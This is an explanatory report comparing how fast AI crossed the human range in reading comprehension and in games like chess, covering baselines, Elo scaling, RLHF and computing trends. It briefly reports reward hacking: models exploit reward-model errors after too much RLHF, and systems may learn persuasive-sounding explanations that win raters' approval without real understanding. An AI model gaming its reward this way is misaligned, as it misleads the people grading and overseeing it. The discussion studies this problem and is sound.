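# How long AI takes to go from average-adult to superhuman language understanding, and whether it is slower than in games

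## What the question asks and how it can be measured

AI researchers usually test language understanding as the ability to read a text and correctly answer questions about what it means. For most of the history of AI, programs did this badly. The crossing time is how long it takes to get from a system that reads as well as an average adult to a system that reads better than any person. This report asks how long that takes and whether it takes longer than it did in games such as chess.

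In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Grace (2015) asked a general version of this question, which was how long AI would take to go from normal human ability to Einstein's. Her main evidence was chess, where programs beat better and better players over about four decades. AI Impacts later turned the question into a research prompt, which *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, took up. The task is to find how long machines took to go from worst performance to average, and from average to superhuman, in every intellectual skill in which they have surpassed people. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists chess, Go, draughts, the video game StarCraft and the detection of an eye disease, but not reading.

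Forecasters care how long AI takes to go from ordinary to superhuman ability because people can use that time to prepare. A gap of decades would let them watch mediocre systems become good ones, while a gap of a few months would leave little warning once an ordinary system appeared. Some writers expect the gap to be short. They argue that all human brains are nearly alike, so the distance from a dull person to a genius must be small. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* counters this view with the slow progress of game programs, but concedes that most of its examples are board games and that other skills may behave differently. Measuring the gap for reading would help show whether they do.

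### A test item, and how systems learn

A language understanding benchmark is a fixed set of questions about written text with an answer key. An invented item might look like this:

> **Passage:** Marta lent Jonas her umbrella on Monday. It didn't rain until Friday, when she walked home and arrived soaked. Jonas was waiting at her door with the umbrella, and he apologized.
>
> **Question:** Did Marta have her umbrella on the walk home?
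>
> **Answer key:** No.

No sentence in the passage states the answer. A reader has to keep track of who holds the umbrella and connect that with the wet clothes. Real benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of items. A program compares each answer with the key and reports the share that match, so 180 matches out of 200 is an accuracy of 90%. Automatic grading is inexpensive, but Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that it limits researchers to tasks a program can grade, which leaves out whole aspects of competent language use. Graham, in a chapter for the OECD, also says that even a very high score holds only for the task and the kind of text tested.

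Today's language models get most of their ability from pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Every error slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Nobody has to label the text first. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Graham describes, learned from about half a trillion words or word pieces.

The strongest game programs of the last decade learned by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and started with random moves. AlphaZero used each finished game to adjust its neural network to predict results better and to favour the moves its search had rated best, then played the next games with the adjusted network.

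Self-play needs a checkable reward, a training signal that a rule or program computes without a human judgement each time. AlphaZero received −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, as determined by the rules of the game. A language model can get the same kind of reward when a program checks its final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. A program can also check answers to the umbrella question, but only because a person wrote the answer key.

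### Which human?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) raises the question "Compared to which humans?" about superintelligence in general. For reading, people commonly mean the average adult, the crowd worker, the expert or the best human.

Definitions of the "average adult" vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, under the same conditions as the AI system, and using the median. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a "well-educated adult". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) counts percentiles only among people who have the skill, so "average" at writing English means average among literate, fluent adults. All three definitions leave out many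 weak readers, so they set the starting point higher than the average of all adults would.

The choice matters even more for the comparison with games. An average adult has practised reading since childhood but has barely practised chess, so the average adult is close to a beginner at chess, and the gap between them and the champion reflects years of training as well as talent. A reader of Grace's post made a related objection in the comments, that the chess record may mainly show how much better trained the best players are. The ordinary club player, who is much stronger than the average adult, might be a fairer match for the ordinary reader.

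A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people obtained under stated conditions. Most published baselines come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Declerck and colleagues traced how researchers had obtained several of them. For one test of whether a sentence follows from another, workers practised on 20 examples, and only those who got at least 65% right continued. Five workers then answered each of 500 questions, and scoring the majority answers gave a baseline of 93.6%. For another test, researchers paid 2,257 workers an average of $3.60 an hour.

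A score based on the majority vote of five workers is not the score of any one person. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time, so voting alone makes average readers score like one very good reader. In practice, workers tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the gain smaller. Low pay and haste lower the score, and nobody can tell from the published figure whether they outweigh the gain from voting.

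Expert and crowd-worker baselines can differ widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%, while the test's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. Both figures appear in a 2026 analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group. A model that scores 60% is therefore far above the crowd-worker baseline but far below the expert one. MMLU tests knowledge more than reading, so the gap is probably much smaller on a plain reading test.

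Morris and colleagues call a system superhuman only if it outperforms 100% of people, so it has to be compared with the best human. Games identify that person through tournaments, which is how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue came to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but reading has no champion to test against. Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers have often estimated the human baseline naively or vaguely and then treated it as the level to beat. Testing a large sample of people doesn't fully solve the problem, because Burnell and colleagues doubt that any practical sample would capture the full range of human ability. They suggest the 99th percentile as a practical high mark, since the uncertainty around a sample's single best score is hard to quantify.

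So passing the human baseline can mean outscoring any of these people, or a committee of them. A model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a suite of English reading tasks, against a human baseline of 89.8, but the AI Index (2021) warned that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task in the suite. Often there is no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed benchmark papers and found that 146 compared models with people and 305 did not.

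The Policy Lab's analysis shows how much the result depends on the choice. It placed groups of people and AI models on one scale of ability, using technical and scientific tests, and found that leading models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. To get this order, the analysts had removed 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain expert, because ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for models, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. Several of the removed tests use questions about everyday situations described in a sentence or two, which is close to what language understanding means here, so the dates are weak evidence about reading.

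### Scores with a top and scores without one

Accuracy stops at 100%. Chess players have an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength inferred from wins and losses, on which only differences between players carry meaning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

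When D = 0, the result is one half. When D = 400, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91, so the stronger player takes about 91% of the points. A lead of 800 points raises this to about 99%. The formula sets no limit on D. AI Impacts puts a chess beginner at around 800 and a world champion at around 2800, and a program can reach 3200 or 3600, with matches against other programs still showing the difference. However, ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, and Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the gaps.

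If the average adult gets 90% on a reading test and the best human reader gets 98%, a system slightly better than that reader might get 99%, and a much better one can get at most 100%. A few errors in the answer key would hide even that difference.

Each percentage point of accuracy also represents a larger gain in ability near the top of the scale. Psychologists' item-response models treat a test roughly as a series of games, in which each question is an opponent and a correct answer is a win. Under the Elo formula, an accuracy of 50% then corresponds to a lead of 0 points over the questions, 90% to about 380 and 99% to about 800. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes a slightly larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 90%. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation assumes equally difficult questions, no lucky guesses and an answer key without errors. But the general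 pattern holds, so accuracy can level off near the human baseline while the underlying ability grows as fast as before.

### Calendar years, training time and computing power

AI Impacts measures a crossing in calendar time, from when a program first reaches one level to when any program, whoever built it, first reaches the next. By this measure, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800. The start is often hard to date. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes this problem in poker, where developers tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, which left little record of when a program first matched an average player.

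The training time of a single system gives a very different answer. In four hours, AlphaZero went from random moves to outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess program already well above any human player, and passed through the entire human range on the way. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion post, does not count those hours as a crossing time, because the first chess programs at a low human level had appeared decades earlier. But it says that AlphaZero's rapid improvement through self-play may be the better guide to how quickly transformative AI systems would cross the human range.

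The four-hour figure also understates the work involved, because AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. That makes 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for one chip. A third measure is therefore the computing power used. In games, Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Jones found this for the board game Hex, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found it for Connect Four and Pentago.

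A rough calculation shows that the same improvement can take far fewer years when computing power grows faster. According to Grace, a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, so the 1,500 points from 1300 to 2800 need 25 to 50 doublings. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI now grows about tenfold a year, from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so 25 to 50 doublings would now take about 8 to 15 years instead of forty. The comparison is loose because Grace's figure is for hardware alone, and the chess programs of that era used their hardware mostly to search positions during play. Also, nobody has measured how many doublings separate an average reader from the best one.

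Calendar time is the right measure of how much warning people get before AI becomes superhuman at a task. It is a poor guide to whether reading is harder for AI than chess, because progress from average-adult to superhuman level that took fewer years in the 2020s may have used far more computing power.

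## The case that language will take longer than games

Game programs passed the best human players and kept improving. Several prominent AI researchers have doubted that language models could do the same with the methods used to build them. They argue that language has no equivalent of winning, that a system learning from human writing may level off near the writers' own ability, that people have to grade the answers, and that the meaning of a text depends on things no set of rules covers.

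These researchers were mostly writing about language models in general, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to reading. An argument may give a reason for slow progress, which more work and money could overcome, or it may describe a level that a training method can never pass. In the second case, a system using only that method would never become a superhuman reader.

### Language has no equivalent of winning

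In a November 2023 talk, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared language models with AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo first learned by imitating the games of strong human players, but Karpathy said that a program trained this way is "only as good as the best human that gives you the training data". AlphaGo then surpassed humans by playing millions of games against itself, with winning as its checkable reward. Karpathy said that language models still had only the imitation stage, because in language generally "there's a lack of reward criterion".

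Developers had a substitute, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, imagined training AlphaGo this way. Raters would compare pairs of Go positions and pick the one they liked better, perhaps 100,000 times, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

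Karpathy expected training AlphaGo on human preferences to fail because what people like in a position is a rough guide to who will win. Worse, AlphaGo would soon find odd positions that the reward model scored highly by accident, because nothing like them had appeared in its training. Language models do the same thing. After too much RLHF, a model may answer many questions with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates that answer as excellent. Developers therefore stop after hundreds or thousands of training steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep training because the rules of Go determine the winner and leave no scoring errors to exploit. Karpathy saw no easy replacement for the reward model in language, and asked, "how do you give an objective reward for summarizing an article?"

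DeepMind's Leike, Krueger and colleagues had earlier identified the lack of suitable reward functions as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real-world problems. They attributed this lack partly to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one but could not write down a rule that would let a program do the same.

Even where a program can check the final answer, a language model learns less from each attempt than AlphaGo did. The notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, on rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, explain why. AlphaGo searched ahead at every turn, so it had a better move to learn from each time. A language model may write more than 100,000 word pieces before a program marks its answer right or wrong, and simple training methods then have to identify which pieces made the difference.

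A system may not need a score for language in general to become a superhuman reader, and if so, none of this would slow progress in reading. Reading is one of the easier parts of language to score, since any comprehension question with an answer key gives a checkable reward. A model also practises reading when developers reward it for other tasks, because it can't solve a mathematics word problem or fix a program from a bug report without understanding the text.

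AI has improved quickly where programs can check the answers. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, noted that the latest models could already solve about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test designed to be extremely hard even for specialists. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, later observed that OpenAI's best coding model could work for an hour and reorganise a whole codebase, while its free voice assistant fumbled very easy questions. He attributed the coding progress partly to rewards that a program can verify. The voice assistant ran on a much older model, though, which weakens the comparison.

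Karpathy presents the missing reward as a problem that is difficult but "not in principle impossible" to solve, so this is an argument for delay. In a later statement reported by The Decoder, he proposed training models in simulated environments where they see the results of their actions, and said the main challenge was building enough varied, high-quality environments. That would take time, but it is ordinary engineering. The argument would look wrong if developers used checkable rewards only for mathematics and code and their models also became much better at interpreting everyday prose, and it would look right if reading stalled while mathematics improved rapidly.

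### Learning from human writing

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but say that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that AI developers have already used most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. It also argues that even an endless supply of human data would lack the discoveries that lie beyond present human understanding, because nobody has written them down yet. For example, a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits in objects, one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago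 by God, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got from each of these explanations to the next by testing ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates their writing can't do.

Silver and Sutton say that learning mainly from experience would remove the limit. By experience they mean data that a system generates by acting and observing the results, so the data get better as the system does. The system's rewards should also come from those results, such as a heart rate or an exam score, and not from an expert's opinion of the action beforehand. Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated about 100 million more using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

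So the limit they describe comes from the training method. They say the shift to learning from experience is imminent and that today's technology is a sufficient basis for it. Sutton is still unimpressed by current language models, and in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver has left DeepMind to found a company based on learning from experience, but The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe language models can go a long way.

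The argument fits physics better than it fits reading. Newton's contemporaries could not have found quantum mechanics in any library, but a reader who misunderstands a contract can usually find everything needed to understand it in the contract or in other documents. A superhuman reader would mostly have to make fewer mistakes and know more of what other people already know. So the argument works only if a system that learns to predict human writing can't understand text better than the writers did. That is doubtful, because the system learns from millions of writers with different knowledge and different blind spots. It could read a medical report with a doctor's vocabulary and an insurance policy with a lawyer's, which few people can do. Experiments have tested whether systems can outdo the people they learn from.

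Even if the premise is true, Silver and Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect slow progress below the top of the human range. Karpathy's imitation-trained Go program levelled off at the strength of the best human in its data, far above the average player. A language model with a similar limit could go from average to expert reading quickly and get stuck only near the top.

A model trained only to predict human text would refute the argument if it read better than the best people. The leading models of 2026 can't provide this test, because their developers also train them with checkable rewards. If one of them read at a superhuman level, Silver and Sutton could fairly attribute that to learning from experience.

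### Who marks a better reading

Suppose a contract requires a tenant to return the flat "in good condition". The best property lawyer available thinks this includes repainting the walls. An AI system answers that it does not, because a definition forty pages earlier excludes ordinary wear. The lawyer has missed the definition and marks the answer wrong. During training, that mark would make the system less likely to give the better reading, and in a test it would lower the system's score.

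Silver and Sutton argue that when people judge an answer by whether it looks right to them, a system can't learn strategies that those people fail to appreciate. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". Chess doesn't have this problem, because a strange move that wins the game counts as good even if nobody understands it. They point out that AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

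People can often recognise an answer they could not have produced, and the argument's weak point is its assumption that they can't. In Karpathy's example, an average rater would struggle to write a poem about paperclips but could easily pick one from several candidates. Similarly, the lawyer can't be expected to remember every definition in a long contract, but can check the system's reading in a minute once it points to the right page. People can therefore train and certify a system that reads better than they do, provided that it can show them evidence they can check.

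This doesn't help with every text. If two readings of an ambiguous letter both fit the words, a rater will tend to choose the one with the more persuasive explanation, so a system can learn to write persuasive explanations without learning to understand the text. Silver and Sutton's preference for results over expert opinion suggests another solution. They would have a person taste a cake and say whether it was good, instead of having an expert judge the recipe. The equivalent for reading is to ask the writer of the letter what it meant, or to see whether someone who acts on the system's interpretation gets what they expected. These checks work for a message from a colleague, but not for a poem by someone who died long ago.

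Because language understanding is hard to mark, AI might pass the best human readers several years before they are convinced of it, which would make the measured crossing time longer than the real one. The difficulty of marking may also slow AI's actual progress, because developers struggle to train a skill that people can barely mark. Newman observes that skills that are easier to measure are easier to automate, and that the tasks where people still lead are increasingly in areas that are hard to measure.

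Researchers could test the argument using texts whose meaning was settled by later evidence, such as instructions that the writer afterwards explained. They would ask a model and the best available readers to interpret the texts without that evidence. If the model did clearly better, people would have confirmed a reading better than the best human one, which would count against the argument. So would finding that experts who disagreed with a model regularly changed their minds after looking at its evidence, and turned out to be right to do so.

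### Context and rare cases

A chess player can find the best move from the position on the board and a few facts about earlier moves, but a reader often needs a lot of information that isn't in the text. In the umbrella story, Jonas still had Marta's umbrella when she walked home in the rain. If Marta later sends him the message "Thanks for the umbrella", a stranger will take it as thanks, while anyone who knows the story will see a joke or a reproach. Whether it is a joke or a reproach depends on how Marta and Jonas get on, which isn't in the message.

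Every conversation has some background of this kind, and the possible combinations of words, speakers, history and purpose are endless. Most are rare, and learning rare cases from examples takes a lot of text. If a system needs 100 examples of a kind of remark that turns up once in a million sentences, it has to read about 100 million sentences. A remark ten times rarer takes ten times as much text. Language also changes while the system is learning it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any system or simulation of it, so a system has to keep updating what it has learned.

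Newman's earlier essay, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), describes what it is like to work on such problems, using driving as its main example. Until a car can stay in its lane, its makers can't collect experience with windblown rubbish, and until it can handle rubbish, it won't drive enough miles to meet many fire engines. Then people start putting traffic cones on the bonnet to confuse it, or it drives into wet concrete. Solving each problem reveals others that nobody had listed, so the remaining work shrinks slowly. Newman thought language tests gave a misleading picture for a related reason. They use tasks such as reading comprehension questions, which need no background and which a new employee could do in the first five minutes of a job.

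The driving example has since turned out differently. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published safety analyses in which its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The cars still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid, and in 2025 the company recalled their software because some had driven past stopped school buses. Rare cases delayed driverless cars by well over a decade after the first promising trials in 2007, but didn't stop them from becoming safer than people on average. Rare cases could likewise delay AI in reading without stopping it from becoming better than people on average, even if it still makes mistakes that a careful reader would avoid.

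The argument also depends on the best people handling rare cases well, and with written language they often don't. A very keen reader might read 50 books a year for 50 years. At 100,000 words a book, that is 250 million words, or about 12 million sentences, so the reader would come across something that occurs once in a million sentences about 12 times. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion words, or over 10 billion sentences, which would include it more than 10,000 times. The model therefore has far more examples of an obscure idiom or an old legal phrase to learn from than a person does.

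A fair comparison would give the machine and a human stranger the same information, since both lack context that nobody wrote down, such as the history between Marta and Jonas. The argument is strongest for the unwritten knowledge that all adults share, such as how a tired person sounds or what people leave out because everyone knows it. It would be much weaker if models' mistakes on unusual remarks fell as quickly as their mistakes on common ones, without developers having to collect examples of each kind.

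Newman's 2025 essay gives a more general reason to expect delay: AI takes longest to catch up at the tasks human brains suit best. Brains are so poorly suited to arithmetic that a phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. They are better suited to chess, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Newman suggests that evolution shaped people to navigate complex social life, which includes much of understanding what others mean. This would help explain why programs took so long to read as well as an average adult. It explains much less about how long they need to get from there to the level of the best reader, since the average adult and the best reader have the same kind of brain. Newman also doubts that human ability is close to a fundamental limit in any task, and expects machines eventually to do everything that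 people can.

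## The case that language will take no longer than games

Adults practise language all their lives, but most have barely played chess. A program that understands text as well as an average adult may therefore already be close to the best human reader, even if reaching that level took decades. Language models may also close the remaining gap faster than chess programs did if they gain more from extra computing power, improve at many skills at once, or have useful abilities that no human reader has.

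### The distance from average to best

Someone who spends four hours a day talking, listening and reading from the age of five has had more than 40,000 hours of practice by 35. A chess player would have to practice eight hours a day for 15 years to match that. Practice usually helps less the more a person has already had, so after thirty years people should be closer in language skill than beginners and champions are in chess.

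A rough calculation suggests that the average adult is much closer to the best in reading than in chess. By AI Impacts' figures, 2,000 Elo points separate a chess beginner from a world champion. Suppose the average adult gets 90% on a reading test and the best reader gets 98%. If each question counts as an opponent, they are only about 290 points apart. On a harder test, with scores of 50% and 95%, the gap is about 510 points. These scores are only examples, and the comparison probably understates the gap in reading. In chess, a slight edge on each move adds up over dozens of moves to an almost certain win, whereas a test question requires only one answer. Small differences between readers would also add up in a long contract, where one misread clause can spoil the whole interpretation.

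The practice argument also rests on the assumption that all 40,000 hours are equally useful. People spend most of those hours on easy conversation, which does little to prepare them to read a tenancy agreement or a scientific paper. If surveys of adult literacy show a wide gap between ordinary and strong readers, lifelong practice has not brought people close together in ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people overestimate the distance between ordinary and exceptional humans in general intelligence. *My Childhood Role Model* places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein from left to right on a scale of intelligence, with the two humans close together and the scale continuing far past Einstein. Both humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have only a few minor genetic differences.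 A chimpanzee's brain design differs much more from either of theirs. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Yudkowsky's diagram shows distances between brain designs, not years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea a forecast about time in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He said AI would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and "a few moments later" it would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten. Yudkowsky has since said that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, but that it still took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

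Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will move quickly through the range of human ability. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely move because something has broken. Mending a fuel tank takes only an afternoon because almost all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. An engineer whose home-made car has just caught up with the slowest rocket car can't expect to catch the fastest one soon. People may likewise differ in intelligence because some carry more harmful mutations, which would produce a wide range of ability however hard it was to design a better mind. Grace's argument removes one reason to expect fast progress through that range, but it gives no reason to think progress will be slow.

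The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that game programs had improved gradually. He tried to reconcile the two in a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. One of his ideas is that the brain is purpose-built for some tasks and has to improvise at others. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. To get a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. A weak chess player may be improvising in a similarly inefficient way, while a master has found a way to use much more of the brain's power.

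Alexander didn't apply this idea to language, but it fits. Children learn to speak without lessons, so the brain is probably purpose-built for speech. The average adult would then already be using most of the brain's power for language, and the best reader could do only a little better. The idea fits listening better than reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and children need lessons to learn it.

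If the idea is right, AI should reach the average adult's level in language late and then quickly become superhuman. The late arrival is easy to mistake for slow progress between those two levels. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a study of how progress depends on computing, begins its chess history with a 1957 program that played like a novice, and programs then needed four decades to beat the world champion. Suppose language programs took 65 years to read as well as the average adult and another five to pass the best reader. Superhuman reading would arrive decades after superhuman chess, but the climb from average to superhuman would take only an eighth as long.

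Alexander's own counterexample was driving. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, so driving should suit them well. Yet in 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers. Waymo's cars have since become safer than human drivers on average, but the delay shows that AI can be slow to cross the human range even in an ability that suits the brain. Language may still differ, because car makers had to collect much of their driving data on the road, while developers of language models could start with the text already on the internet.

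Alexander thought a very wide range of human intelligence best explained the data. On an imaginary scale of animal intelligence, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 would, at the same pace, need another 45 to reach 200. He expected steady progress in common sense and political judgement to be as slow as it had been in chess. But he made up the scores to account for the slow progress of game programs, so they are not independent evidence about language.

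### What extra computing power buys

Chess programs may also have been slow because they gained little from better hardware. Against the 30 to 60 Elo points that a chess program gains from each doubling, Grace estimated that human brains gain more like 300 points per doubling in size. AI that worked more like a brain might therefore cross the human range faster. Since nobody can double a brain, she calculated the figure from differences between people:

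1. The standard deviation of brain size, a measure of how much people vary, is about 10%. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
2. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so seven standard deviations of size go with roughly two of intelligence.
3. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, two standard deviations of intelligence are worth about one of chess skill, or roughly 300 Elo points.

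Grace called the calculation "very rough" and the correlations "problematic but nevertheless suggestive". She left open whether human intelligence gains more from hardware than existing programs do, and whether hardware matters much compared with software.

Newer figures make the difference smaller. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. They found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, which selective reporting had probably inflated. With 0.24, Grace's method gives about 250 Elo points per doubling of brain size. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, chess programs gained 242 points from each tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. Brains would then gain about three times as much per doubling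 as chess programs, rather than the five to ten times Grace's figures implied.

The calculation also assumes that brain size causes the difference in ability. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), a blog post, points out that human brains vary in size by less than a factor of two, while people's abilities differ enormously. In machine learning, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the size of the model or its training data, so such small differences in brain size should hardly matter. The post suggests that harmful mutations may partly explain the differences in ability, perhaps by making signals in the brain noisier. If so, most of the difference between an average reader and an excellent one has little to do with brain size, and we can infer little from Grace's comparison about what a larger computer would achieve.

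Language models provide a more direct test. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 had the equivalent of roughly 10 to 30 times as much computing power. It scored 1.4 standard deviations higher on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, 1.2 higher on the LSAT, the law school exam, and 0.5 higher on the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, for college applicants. Redwood estimates a gain of about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in computing power, with wide uncertainty, whereas a brain-size calculation like Grace's implies two to six.

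One standard deviation is close to what chess programs gained. Grace estimates that a standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 Elo points, so their 242-point gain is about 0.8 of one. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, may have gained two to four standard deviations, though Redwood Research read that figure off the curve of a single training run. So language models have not shown the large advantage that Grace thought brain-like AI might have.

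Language models could still cross the human range much faster than chess programs did if effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year. In a group of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. If a model gains one standard deviation with each tenfold increase, it would cover that distance in about five years. The computing power that chess programs used grew by only 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, and at that rate the 2,000 points from beginner to champion would take 53 years.

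The five-year figure is probably too low. It starts from the median exam taker, who is likely to read better than the average adult, and it assumes that gains stay as large near the top of the human range, where Redwood Research expects slower progress. But even if it took 15 years, reading would still take far less time than chess did.

### One method for many skills

Programmers wrote separate programs for chess, Go, poker and backgammon, using different algorithms, so progress in one game did little for the others. Pretraining improves many language skills together, because grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the world all help a model predict text. Developers therefore don't have to start again for each skill, such as understanding legal definitions or irony, although in 2015 Grace saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

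On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's single scale of ability, leading models would reach the level of top performers, such as elite mathematicians, in October 2027 if the trend continued in a straight line, less than five years after they passed the average human. But the analysts left out most common-sense tests, so this estimate applies only to the skills they kept, which they chose partly because those skills improve together.

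METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a more varied set of skills. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a person would need to do them. It found that this length grows exponentially at similar rates in different fields, but from very different levels. Across all economically valuable work, it expects the lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude. The similar growth rates support the idea that one method improves many skills. But a skill that lags by a factor of 100 needs almost seven doublings to reach the leading skill's current level.

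AI could take a long time to go from average to superhuman language understanding even if each skill improves quickly, because some skills may reach the average level later than others. Suppose understanding a text takes four skills, and AI needs three years to go from average to better than the best human in each. If it reaches the average level in the first skill now and in the others two, four and six years from now, it will be superhuman in all four in nine years. That is nine years after the first skill reached the average level, but only three years after all four had. Which period to count depends on whether a system with a superb vocabulary and a poor sense of irony already qualifies as an average reader.

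Alexander suggested something similar about driving. He thought self-driving cars already judged distances better than people did but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems with this mix of strengths and weaknesses "savant" AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, she uses the idea to criticise the assumption that AI moves along a single line from narrow skills to human level and beyond.

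Chess programs were uneven too. Alexander notes that people remained better at parts of chess long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that teams of a person and a computer could do better than either alone. The programs still counted as superhuman because they won despite their weaknesses. Reading has no overall result like winning a game, so people would disagree about whether a system that interprets contracts extremely well but misses obvious sarcasm had passed the best readers.

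### Memory, speed and languages

A person who reaches the last page of a 300-page contract has forgotten most of the exact wording of the first page. A language model that takes in the whole contract at once can compare any two clauses, although it may still overlook one. It can also reread the text many times without getting tired. Redwood Research guesses that future AI systems that do AI research will think five times as fast as people and gain another factor of three by working at all hours.

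The 24 official language versions of a European Union regulation are equally binding. A model that knows all 24 languages can compare them, which no human lawyer can do, and may find that a phrase that is ambiguous in English has only one possible meaning in Finnish. But knowing Finnish doesn't help with Marta's message to Jonas about the umbrella. Reading faster doesn't help much either, since a reader who misses the reproach the first time may miss it again on the tenth reading.

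Computers already had large advantages in speed and memory when chess programs were improving slowly, but those advantages may help more in reading. Much of what separates an expert reader from an average one is knowledge, which a model can learn from text. By contrast, a chess player who has memorised every published game still has to find good moves in new positions.

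## What a test score can show once models match people

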